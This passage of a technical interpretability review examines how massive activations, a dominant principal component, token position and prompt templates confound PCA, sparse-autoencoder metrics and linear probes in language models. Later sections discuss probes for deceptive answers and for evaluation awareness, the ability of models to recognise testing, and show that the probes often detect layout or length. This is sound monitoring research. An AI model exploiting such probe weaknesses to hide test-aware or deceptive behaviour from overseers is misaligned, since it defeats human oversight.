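No study has measured this exact leak, but Li and Subramani (2025) report a related result in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They built difference-of-means vectors for grammatical features such as tense, and tested whether adding them changed how a classifier labeled the activation. Steering was weaker in the middle layers of models where a few principal components held nearly all the variance, though probes still predicted the features accurately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this concentration coincided with activation values of about 8,000. Massive activations can also distort PCA and SAE scores. The steering result does not show that a spike leaked into the vectors, because a vector of a given strength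 may have less effect on a very large activation.

Li and Subramani found maximum values of only 30–40 in Llama 3 8B, whereas Raman and colleagues found values of about 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. Li and Subramani measured the activations of words, and Llama models usually place a special start token before the first word. The spike would occur at that token instead of at a word. In a Qwen model without a start token, the spike would occur at the first word of the sentence.

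### By-product or function

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are necessary to the model or a by-product of the transformer's design that can be removed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7B Llama-style model from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. Their "sink ratio" is the share of attention heads that place, on average, more than 30% of their attention on one position in the first half of the text.

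| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra RMSNorm limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so an extreme value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. Both changes greatly reduced the spikes but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions produced far fewer sinks but made the spikes ten times as large. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these cases.

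This design can show that a model trained in another way predicts text equally well without large spikes, but not that an existing model could work without them. Llama 2 7B could not when an experiment set them to zero. The spikes could still have started as a by-product, since the rest of a model can adapt to a by-product and come to depend on it.

Qiu and colleagues got a less favourable result with DynamicTanh, which raised the loss of their 2B model by 0.259, or about 30% higher perplexity. The learning rate may explain why the results differ. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh version diverged at every rate they tried above 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 as their standard rate, so they may not have tested the higher rates at which RMSNorm and its outliers help keep training stable. The models also differed in size and data,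 and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

Qiu and colleagues found further evidence that massive activations serve a function by clipping activations. When they kept RMSNorm but capped all values at 100, training diverged. After they added a learned gate to the attention blocks, which lets the model scale attention outputs directly, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. An and colleagues had isolated the same scaling function in five small GPT-2 models. A learned bias on the attention output did not prevent outliers, whether it was fixed or varied with the context, but the two versions that could also scale the output had no outliers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) likewise found that gating reduced both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M.

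Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different explanation, that massive activations exist only because the residual stream serves as both the model's workspace and the source of its output. If so, separating the two roles should remove them. Vemula built 160-million- and 290-million-parameter models with a "scratch" stream, which blocks can write to and erase, and a protected "commitment" stream, from which the model computes its output.

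The outlier reappeared in the commitment stream. In the 290M model, the largest coordinate there had an average size 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. But its size at the first token was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, compared with 1.0 in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to the commitment stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula takes the outlier's return as evidence that the model needs it.

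The experiment counts against the two-jobs explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the outlier is necessary. The outlier was in coordinate 22 of both streams, and it may have been copied from the scratch stream to the commitment stream, since the map between them starts as an exact copy. The standard model's ratio of 1.0 also means that its outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was closer to an outlier dimension than to a massive activation. Vemula trained each configuration only once. All reached similar perplexity, including one whose extra normalization of queries and keys nearly eliminated the concentration at the first token.

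Massive activations could also protect the first token from excessive updates during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) observed that this token receives unusually large gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) because so many later tokens attend to it. The derivative of RMSNorm is proportional to 1/‖h‖, so a larger activation h receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this relation in a 51M model by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in proportion to 1/‖h‖ whichever coordinate they removed, so the effect depends on the length of the whole vector rather than on any particular coordinate. They also found that weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, limits how large the values grow.

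The two sides are compatible if models need a way to scale down attention outputs but do not need massive activations to do it. Standard transformers have no explicit gate, so they use a sink, and massive activations are an easy way to make one when the model normalizes each block's input. This would explain why gates remove both, and why the extra RMSNorm removes most of the massive activations but not the sinks. It does not establish how much massive activations contribute to stable training at high learning rates.

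## How one dominant axis distorts PCA and sparse autoencoders

Massive activations occur at very few tokens, but they are large enough to account for most of the variance in a model's activations. The first principal component (PC1) then lies along their direction, so PCA mainly reflects those few tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also get a near-perfect reconstruction score even if it reconstructs the rest of the activation poorly.

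In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the problem in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They recorded five million activations from the middle layer of each model on Wikipedia text. The first principal component accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance.

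### How a few tokens determine PC1

Suppose that a share p of tokens has the value M in one coordinate and all other tokens have 0. The variance of that coordinate is

p(1 − p)M²

With p = 1.4% and M = 3,000, the variance along the spike direction is about 124,000. If the variances in all other directions add up to 4,000, the spike direction accounts for 97% of the total. The values of 3,000 and 4,000 are illustrative, but 1.4% is the share of GPT-2's tokens that Delisle and Tan found to have unusually long vectors. In a PCA of every token from a set of honest and deceptive answers, PC1 would separate spike tokens from ordinary ones, regardless of whether the answers were honest or deceptive.

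The obvious precaution is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 without it and got very different results from one model to another:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without its start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

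In Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, enough later tokens have spikes to keep PC1 dominant even without the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result depends on how the researcher prepares the text. Leaving out the special start token solves the problem, but if the text begins with an ordinary word instead, leaving out the first position hardly helps, presumably because later tokens then have spikes too.

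PC1's share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M it rose from 5% in the token embeddings to 93% after layer 3, stayed above 87% through layer 8, and had fallen to 6% after the final normalization. This is what one would expect if early blocks write the spikes and late blocks cancel them.

### The most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan mainly studied TopK SAEs. For each token, a TopK SAE keeps the largest coefficients (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize the size of the coefficients it keeps. For each model, they trained several SAEs that differed only in their random seed and checked which features recurred in another run. A feature counted as recurring if the other SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They also ranked features by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction error rises when the feature's coefficient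 is set to zero.

If a model depends heavily on a feature, one might expect every training run to find it. In the models with the most dominant PC1, the opposite happened:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 features that recur | All features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6% | 63% |
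| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92% | 58% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Seven of the ten models showed this pattern. The exceptions were the two Gemma models and Pythia-70M, where PC1 accounted for about 82% of the variance or less.

The inversion affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, a higher share than in the SAE as a whole. But researchers often choose features to study from the top of such a list.

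The features that failed to recur were partly aligned with PC1. Of the features with a squared cosine to PC1 between about 0.01 and 0.6, at most 2.6% recurred. Features below that range recurred at the ordinary rate, and those above it recurred in every run, although half of the models had none above it. Delisle and Tan call the features in the intermediate range "tiles" because together they cover PC1. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles. They made up about 1% of its active features, but their share of the total importance was up to 66 times their share of active features.

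### Many ways to rebuild one axis

Let PC1 be the first of three coordinates, and suppose that an activation is (100, 0, 0). An SAE could rebuild it from the single feature (1, 0, 0) with a coefficient of 100. It could also use two features whose second coordinates cancel:

250·(0.2, 0.98, 0) + 250·(0.2, −0.98, 0) = (100, 0, 0)

or two features whose third coordinates cancel:

250·(0.2, 0, 0.98) + 250·(0.2, 0, −0.98) = (100, 0, 0)

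All three solutions are exact. If the SAE can use at least two features, the TopK training loss is the same for all three, so which one it learns can depend on the random seed. The two pairs would not match each other, since the cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other has an absolute value of only 0.04. Delisle and Tan prove that an isolated axis like this one has infinitely many exact solutions.

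Removing one feature from the first pair leaves (50, 245, 0) or (50, −245, 0), which is 250 units away from the correct activation. Removing both gives an error of only 100, so ablating one feature can do more damage than ablating the pair. Most of the larger error is outside PC1, because the remaining feature's second coordinate is no longer cancelled.

The same thing happens in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan removed the contributions of the 50 most important features, first one at a time and then all together. They also repeated this with only the part of each contribution along PC1, and with only the part outside it. The rise in prediction error (cross-entropy, in nats per token) was as follows:

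| Removal | Whole contribution | Part along PC1 | Part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 features together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

If one feature is removed, the others still supply most of PC1, but nothing cancels their components outside PC1. Removing all 50 features eliminates PC1 itself and much of the cancellation problem. The high importance of any single feature therefore comes mostly from how the SAE divided the axis, not from what the feature represents.

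The inversion depends partly on setting coefficients to zero, which is a harsh intervention. Delisle and Tan also replaced each positive coefficient with another positive value that the same feature takes elsewhere. By this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. A tile in GPT-2 probably has about the same coefficient at every spike token, so the replacement would leave the cancellation nearly intact.

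### How a high score hides error elsewhere

Researchers usually score an SAE by the share of variance it explains. The unexplained share U is the average squared error divided by the total variance:

U = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − μ‖²

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and μ is the offset. Both the squared error and the variance are sums of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

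U = w·U(PC1) + (1 − w)·U(rest)

where U(PC1) is the unexplained share of the variance along PC1, and U(rest) is the unexplained share of the variance in all other directions. An SAE gains most by rebuilding PC1 first, and Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3% of the total error was along PC1. Setting U(PC1) to zero gives

U(rest) / U ≈ 1/(1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is about 0.97, so the reported score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 33. On text not used to train the SAEs, w was 0.9685 and the measured factor was 31.7. The SAEs left 0.44% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.1% of the variance outside PC1.

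The factor grows quickly as w approaches 1. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was about 890, and the SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Comparing models by the usual score, total variance explained, is therefore misleading. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs left a share of total variance unexplained that was 180 times smaller than for Gemma-2-9B, but the Gemma SAEs did better outside PC1, where they left only 22% unexplained.

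The variance outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call "content", includes some content but also the effects of token position and word frequency. A low U(rest) would therefore not by itself mean that the SAE has captured the model's concepts.

Many published SAEs avoid the problem through preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalize every activation first. The ratio of U(rest) to U is 1.03 after that step, but 10.9 for the same SAE when measured on the original activations. The training data for Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, excluded extremely long activations. In the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, the ratio was between 92 and 220 on all tokens, but about 1.03 once they dropped the longest 0.8% of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models, the median ratio was 2.1.

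### Penalizing or bypassing PC1

The three-coordinate example suggests that penalising the sum of the coefficients could help. The single aligned feature needs a coefficient of 100, whereas each pair needs two of 250, so the penalty would favour the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction hardly changed. SAEs of an older design, which always includes this kind of penalty, had rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

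But with the penalty, the number of partly aligned features in each GPT-2 SAE rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the example predicts a single aligned feature. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, and they became much more consistent from run to run. Recurrence therefore doesn't rule out structural features, since a feature can recur in nearly every run and still owe part of its importance to PC1.

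The other remedy, the PC1 bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each centred activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the original component back to the SAE's output before the model continues. In the models with the inversion, recurrence among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The bypass also improved reconstruction, reducing the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models. At spike tokens, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 coefficients on PC1-aligned features, and the bypass frees them for other uses. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard SAE also used about 27 coefficients this way at ordinary tokens, compared with three in GPT-2, which may be why Qwen improved the most. When the researchers replaced each model's activations with the SAE's output, the bypass reduced the resulting damage to Qwen's predictions by 44%.

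A researcher can get much of the benefit without retraining an existing SAE. Delisle and Tan removed from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of the active features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

The researchers tested whether the corrected rankings pick more useful features by trying to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" with edits to five features from the top 50. An edit succeeded if copying the features' values from a sentence with a different subject changed the verb, but copying them from a sentence with a different distracting noun did not.

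| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 64% |

The most "important" features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were useless for this task, even though removing any one of them could do considerable damage. The gains were modest except in Pythia-1.4B.

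Other tests gave mixed results. Delisle and Tan had one language model write a description of each top feature and another use it to predict where the feature was active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the bypass raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. A high score doesn't show that a feature represents a concept. Llama's tiles, for example, are active almost only at the start token, so a description such as "the beginning of a text" would predict their activity very well.

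The bypass also changed the average accuracy of text classifiers built from 20 SAE features by less than one percentage point in every model. These classifiers use features chosen for their relation to the label, so they are unlikely to include tiles. The bypass did not make SAEs stable in general either, since only 44–68% of all features recurred with or without it.

### What PC1 encodes

In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between the PC1 coordinate and activation length. About 3% of the tokens have very long vectors and extreme PC1 coordinates. Their distance from the other tokens would produce a correlation close to 1 even if length and PC1 were unrelated among ordinary tokens, so the correlation shows only that PC1 separates the long vectors from the rest. PC1 also had a cosine of 0.95 with the offset, so in this model the offset and the massive activations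 lie along almost the same axis.

PC1 contains very little information about the topic or sentiment of a text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four classification tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions), using the average activation over up to 64 tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the average accuracy was 83.9% both with and without PC1. A probe given only the PC1 coordinate reached 38.7%, compared with about 35% for random guessing on balanced classes. The other models gave similar results. The small advantage over guessing could come from text length, which affects how much a spike contributes to the average.

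To test length directly, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three probes for each concept: one on the raw activation, one on the activation rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. On four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the probes on rescaled activations did about as well as those on raw activations, while the probes on length alone were near chance. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, where massive activations are less common than at the first, so the result extends the finding to ordinary differences in length, at least for these concepts.

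An activation's length still affects the model's output. Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly towards a concept, then varied their length without changing their direction. Making them 20% longer than the original activations reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measured effect on the concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

PC1 matters too, but in some models only through a fixed pattern. Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coordinate at every token, either with its overall mean or with its mean at that token position. The model's cross-entropy changed as follows:

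| Model | Unchanged | Overall mean | Mean at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B work properly only when PC1 has its usual value at each position, but they perform almost as well when it no longer varies with the text. This is strong evidence that PC1 is structural in these two models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing PC1 with its average at each position still did a lot of damage. PC1's later spikes probably occur at different positions in different texts, so the average would put them in the wrong places.

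If the axis with the most variance carries little information about concepts, concept directions might lie mainly along axes with little variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report evidence for this from 17 models and 27 word-level concepts, such as verb tense, male–female and country–capital. They took the axes from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every item in the vocabulary. They added axes in order of decreasing variance until these covered half of a concept vector's squared length, and recorded how much of the matrix's total variance those axes held. A higher figure means that more of the vector lies along low-variance axes. The average was 93% for difference-of-means vectors and 76% for random directions.

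The pattern did not hold in every model. In two small Llama models the concept vectors were no different from random directions by this measure, and in OLMoE-1B-7B they tended toward high-variance axes. A difference of means could also produce the pattern artificially, since subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE features and probes, and again found a tendency toward low-variance axes. But the probe result is weak in at least one model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe directions averaged −0.185 and random directions averaged −0.175 on an index where lower values mean a stronger tendency toward low-variance axes.

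This result concerns the variance of the unembedding matrix, whereas PC1 is the dominant axis of the activations. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of activations may have a different structure. The classification results with PC1 removed are therefore more direct evidence that concepts do not depend on PC1.

### Frequently active features

An SAE is supposed to learn features that are active on few tokens, but some are active on a large share of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, count a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They argue that many dense features reflect something real in the model, though researchers had suspected that these features were a flaw of the training method.

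Their main evidence is a retraining test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features as before.

The test shows that dense features come from a particular part of the activations, but not that each one represents a single thing. Delisle and Tan's tiles would pass a similar test, since GPT-2's SAEs had about 65 tiles each when trained on full activations and none when trained without PC1. PC1 is a real property of the activations, but its division into tiles is largely arbitrary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues recognize that, for dense features too, an SAE could find the right subspace and still divide it along directions the model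 does not use.

Most dense features that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in antipodal pairs, two features that point in nearly opposite directions. SAE coefficients usually cannot be negative, so each feature in a pair covers one side of an axis.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the best SAE with a penalty on coefficient size needs at most two features for data along a single axis. When the penalty is small, the SAE rebuilds each value x as a baseline b plus or minus a coefficient of size |x − b|. The best baseline is the median, because it minimizes the sum of these sizes. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 9, the median is 0, no value is below it, and one feature is enough. If they are −6, −2, 1, 3 and 8, the median is 1, and the SAE needs a feature for each side. An axis therefore gets a pair of features when it is active more than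 half the time. Each feature in the pair is active on at most half of the data, which fits the dense features found in practice.

The proof assumes a penalty that TopK SAEs lack, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found antipodal pairs in TopK SAEs too. A pair is also efficient under TopK because it uses only one coefficient at a time, whereas tiles use several. GPT-2's tiles may survive because spike tokens are rare and contain little else for the SAE to reconstruct, so using extra coefficients on them barely worsens reconstruction.

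To find out what dense features do, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted those of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

| Class | What the features track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Mostly early layers; distance from the start of the text in all layers |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
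| Context-binding | The current topic within one text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which regulate the model's certainty | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| PCA | PC1 | Various layers |

These classes cover fewer than half of the dense features. The PCA class is an antipodal pair that reconstructs most of PC1. Delisle and Tan likewise found two strongly aligned features in Gemma-2-2B, and both recurred in every run. But the two papers may describe different axes, because the published SAEs that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used exclude the start token, which causes most of PC1's dominance in this model.

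Most of the classes describe real features that few people would call concepts. The context-binding features are harder to classify because they look like concepts within any single text. One pair of these features from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model towards one side of such a pair and asked another language model to judge which side the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge answered "unclear" in only 4% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 71% when the examples came from other texts. A researcher who looked only at the first text could easily name one of the features "casinos", and steering within that text would seem to confirm the name. The pair may still have some general meaning too abstract for the judge to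 recognize.

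## Token position and prompt templates

Some dense SAE features track token position because a transformer needs information about word order. Attention on its own treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding, and so directly to the residual stream. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream itself, but the residual stream still ends up containing position information.

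### The shape of the position effect

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) reported that the positional part of a transformer's vectors follows a helix. Song and Zhong then used about 6,400 texts to estimate the position effect pos(t), the average activation at position t minus the offset, in several pretrained models. In GPT-2, pos(t) traces a smooth curve, often a spiral, that takes up about 11 of the model's 768 dimensions. The curve is smooth because neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and a smooth curve needs few dimensions. The position effects are also nearly at right angles to the context effects.

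This tidy picture fits older models better than newer ones:

| Model | How the model gets position | Size of position effect relative to centred activations | Cosine with context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector added to embedding | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vector added to embedding | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | Attention penalty that grows with distance | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
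| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

In Llama 2, position is a smaller part of the activation but overlaps more with context.

### How position gets into a RoPE model

Language models that generate text have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over these tokens, the fifth token gives the first token 1/5 of its attention, and the fiftieth gives it 1/50. The head's output therefore contains a different amount of the first token's vector at each position, and later blocks can use that amount to determine position.

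Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for such effects in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted attention scores from the distance between two tokens, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the tokens' absolute positions. The improvement was largest for the first five tokens, about a quarter as large for the next seven, half of that up to the 25th token, and small afterwards. Removing the causal mask eliminated 65–91% of the improvement, though this share is approximate because removing the mask also changes the activations.

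The difference between 5 and 15 tokens may therefore matter more than the difference between 105 and 115. But the method added position only as a linear effect on attention scores, so it could have missed other effects of position in the residual stream.

Encoders, which read a whole text at once to fill in missing words, have no causal mask. This makes it easier to see what each position encoding contributes. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space!*, trained four small six-layer encoders. Three used standard encodings: RoPE, a learned bias for the distance between tokens, or a learned position vector added to the embedding. The fourth kept a 48-dimensional position stream apart from a 720-dimensional semantic stream, and predicted missing words from the semantic stream alone. Linear probes then tried to recover a token's position in the text and its position within its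 sentence. The table gives the share of variance they explained (R²):

| Activations | Position in text, third layer | Position in text, last layer | Position in sentence, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Distance bias | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Added position vector | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Separate streams: position only | 0.95 | – | 0.06 |
| Separate streams: semantic only | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

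Two principal components accounted for 94.1% of the variance of the learned position vectors in the separate position stream, compared with 23.4% in the model that added these vectors to the embedding. This fits the low-dimensional curve that Song and Zhong found.

But the separation was incomplete, because position within the sentence was almost entirely in the semantic stream. All four models encoded it well, including the one with RoPE. Removing a model's absolute-position directions would therefore leave a direction for "near the end of a sentence" largely intact.

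The model with added position vectors lost most of its position information in the last layer. Lequeu and colleagues traced this at least partly to the training task, because the position stream showed a similar loss when they made the model predict words from both streams. A concept vector from a middle layer may therefore still contain position information even if the last layer has little. These results come from small encoders, and no one has repeated the experiment in a large generative model.

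### How position enters a concept vector

When a researcher reads activations for the two classes at different token positions, t₁ and t₀, the difference of means includes pos(t₁) − pos(t₀), as in the earlier example of longer deceptive answers.

Averaging over all tokens does not remove the length effect, even without first-token spikes. Suppose pos(t) grows by a fixed vector c at every token. The average over a text of n tokens is then c(n + 1)/2 plus a constant, so the averages for texts of n₁ and n₀ tokens differ by c(n₁ − n₀)/2, which is half the difference between their last tokens.

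A prompt template is the fixed text around the part of a prompt that varies. It can include a system message, answer labels or the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. If one class of prompts has a longer system message, every token after that message is at a later position. Those tokens can also attend to the extra words, so matching positions alone would not remove the template's effect.

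The classes in standard datasets can differ greatly in length. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that length alone separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.80 in a dataset widely used to find refusal directions. AUROC is the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

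### A perfect probe that detects only position

Suppose that honest answers have 20–29 tokens, deceptive answers have 30–39, and a researcher records the activation at the last token of each. Suppose also that one coordinate of the activation equals the token's position, and that nothing in the activation represents honesty. A probe that labels an answer "deceptive" when this coordinate is above 29.5 is 100% accurate, including on new answers in the same length ranges.

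A position-balanced test set exposes the problem. Half of each class now has 20–29 tokens and half has 30–39, with the same spread of lengths in both classes. The probe's accuracy becomes:

| | 20–29 tokens | 30–39 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 0% |
| Deceptive | 0% | 100% |

Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

A direction can contain information about honesty even when the probe's accuracy is 50%. Suppose another probe adds 3 to the score of a long answer and 1 to the score of a deceptive one, and labels every score above 2 "deceptive". The four groups score 0 (honest, short), 1 (deceptive, short), 3 (honest, long) and 4 (deceptive, long), which gives the same table. Yet among answers of similar length, the deceptive ones always score higher. The AUROC within each length group is 1 for this probe and 0.5 for the one that detects only position, so researchers should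 report this AUROC along with the accuracy in each group.

Sometimes a balanced test set is impossible because the label depends on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem for probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

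### When the probe detects the template

Prompt templates can confound research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Many studies train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answer options, so the probe may be detecting the layout instead.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two factors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She matched the lengths of benchmark questions and user requests, then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. For evaluation prompts without the benchmark layout, she used opening lines from a dialogue test. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation":

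| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue-test openings | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout of the user requests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the probe.

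The success of the other probe is harder to interpret. All its "deployment" prompts came from one collection of user conversations, and all its "evaluation" prompts came from academic datasets. The test prompts came from these same sources, so the probe could have succeeded by learning to recognize the sources. The experiment is strong evidence that the usual probe detects layout, but weaker evidence that the new one detects evaluation.

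Noël removed differences in content by placing identical tasks in different templates. He wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then computed a difference of means for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different combinations averaged 0.37. Reading the last token instead of averaging gave nearly the same result (0.98 and 0.35).

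Even 0.37 overstates the agreement, because some of these combinations share one of their two templates. Noël estimated that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all 36. Two directions with no template in common would therefore have a cosine of about 0.27.

Adding more tasks would not help, because a single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set. But the choice of template could reverse a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and it was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15.

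### Which token to read

A researcher also has to choose the token at which to record the activation. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) changed which token they used during the study. They were looking for a direction for short-term versus long-term preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each text contained a question and one possible answer, inside the model's chat template.

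They first read the last token of the prompt, which was the newline after the word "assistant". This token is the same in every prompt, so it can only differ between the classes through what attention has brought to it. They then switched to the last token of the answer itself:

| | Newline at end of template | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | About 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

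The new token made the classes easier to separate and gave a much longer vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that the first vector was "essentially normalized noise", but the results do not show this, because the first probe was right 93% of the time and a probe using only noise would be right about half the time. The test set had 60 pairs of answers, or 120 texts, so the second probe's 99.2% accuracy means one error. If the first probe had the same test set, it made about eight errors.

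The length of a vector is a poor measure of how well it separates two classes, because separation also depends on the spread within each class. If two class means are 2.6 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.9 along that direction, a threshold halfway between them is about 93% accurate for normally distributed data. If the means are 30 apart and the standard deviation is 15, accuracy is only 84%. The paper also describes its steering vector as a difference of means in one place and as the probe's weights in another. If the vector is the probe's weights, its length depends partly on training settings.

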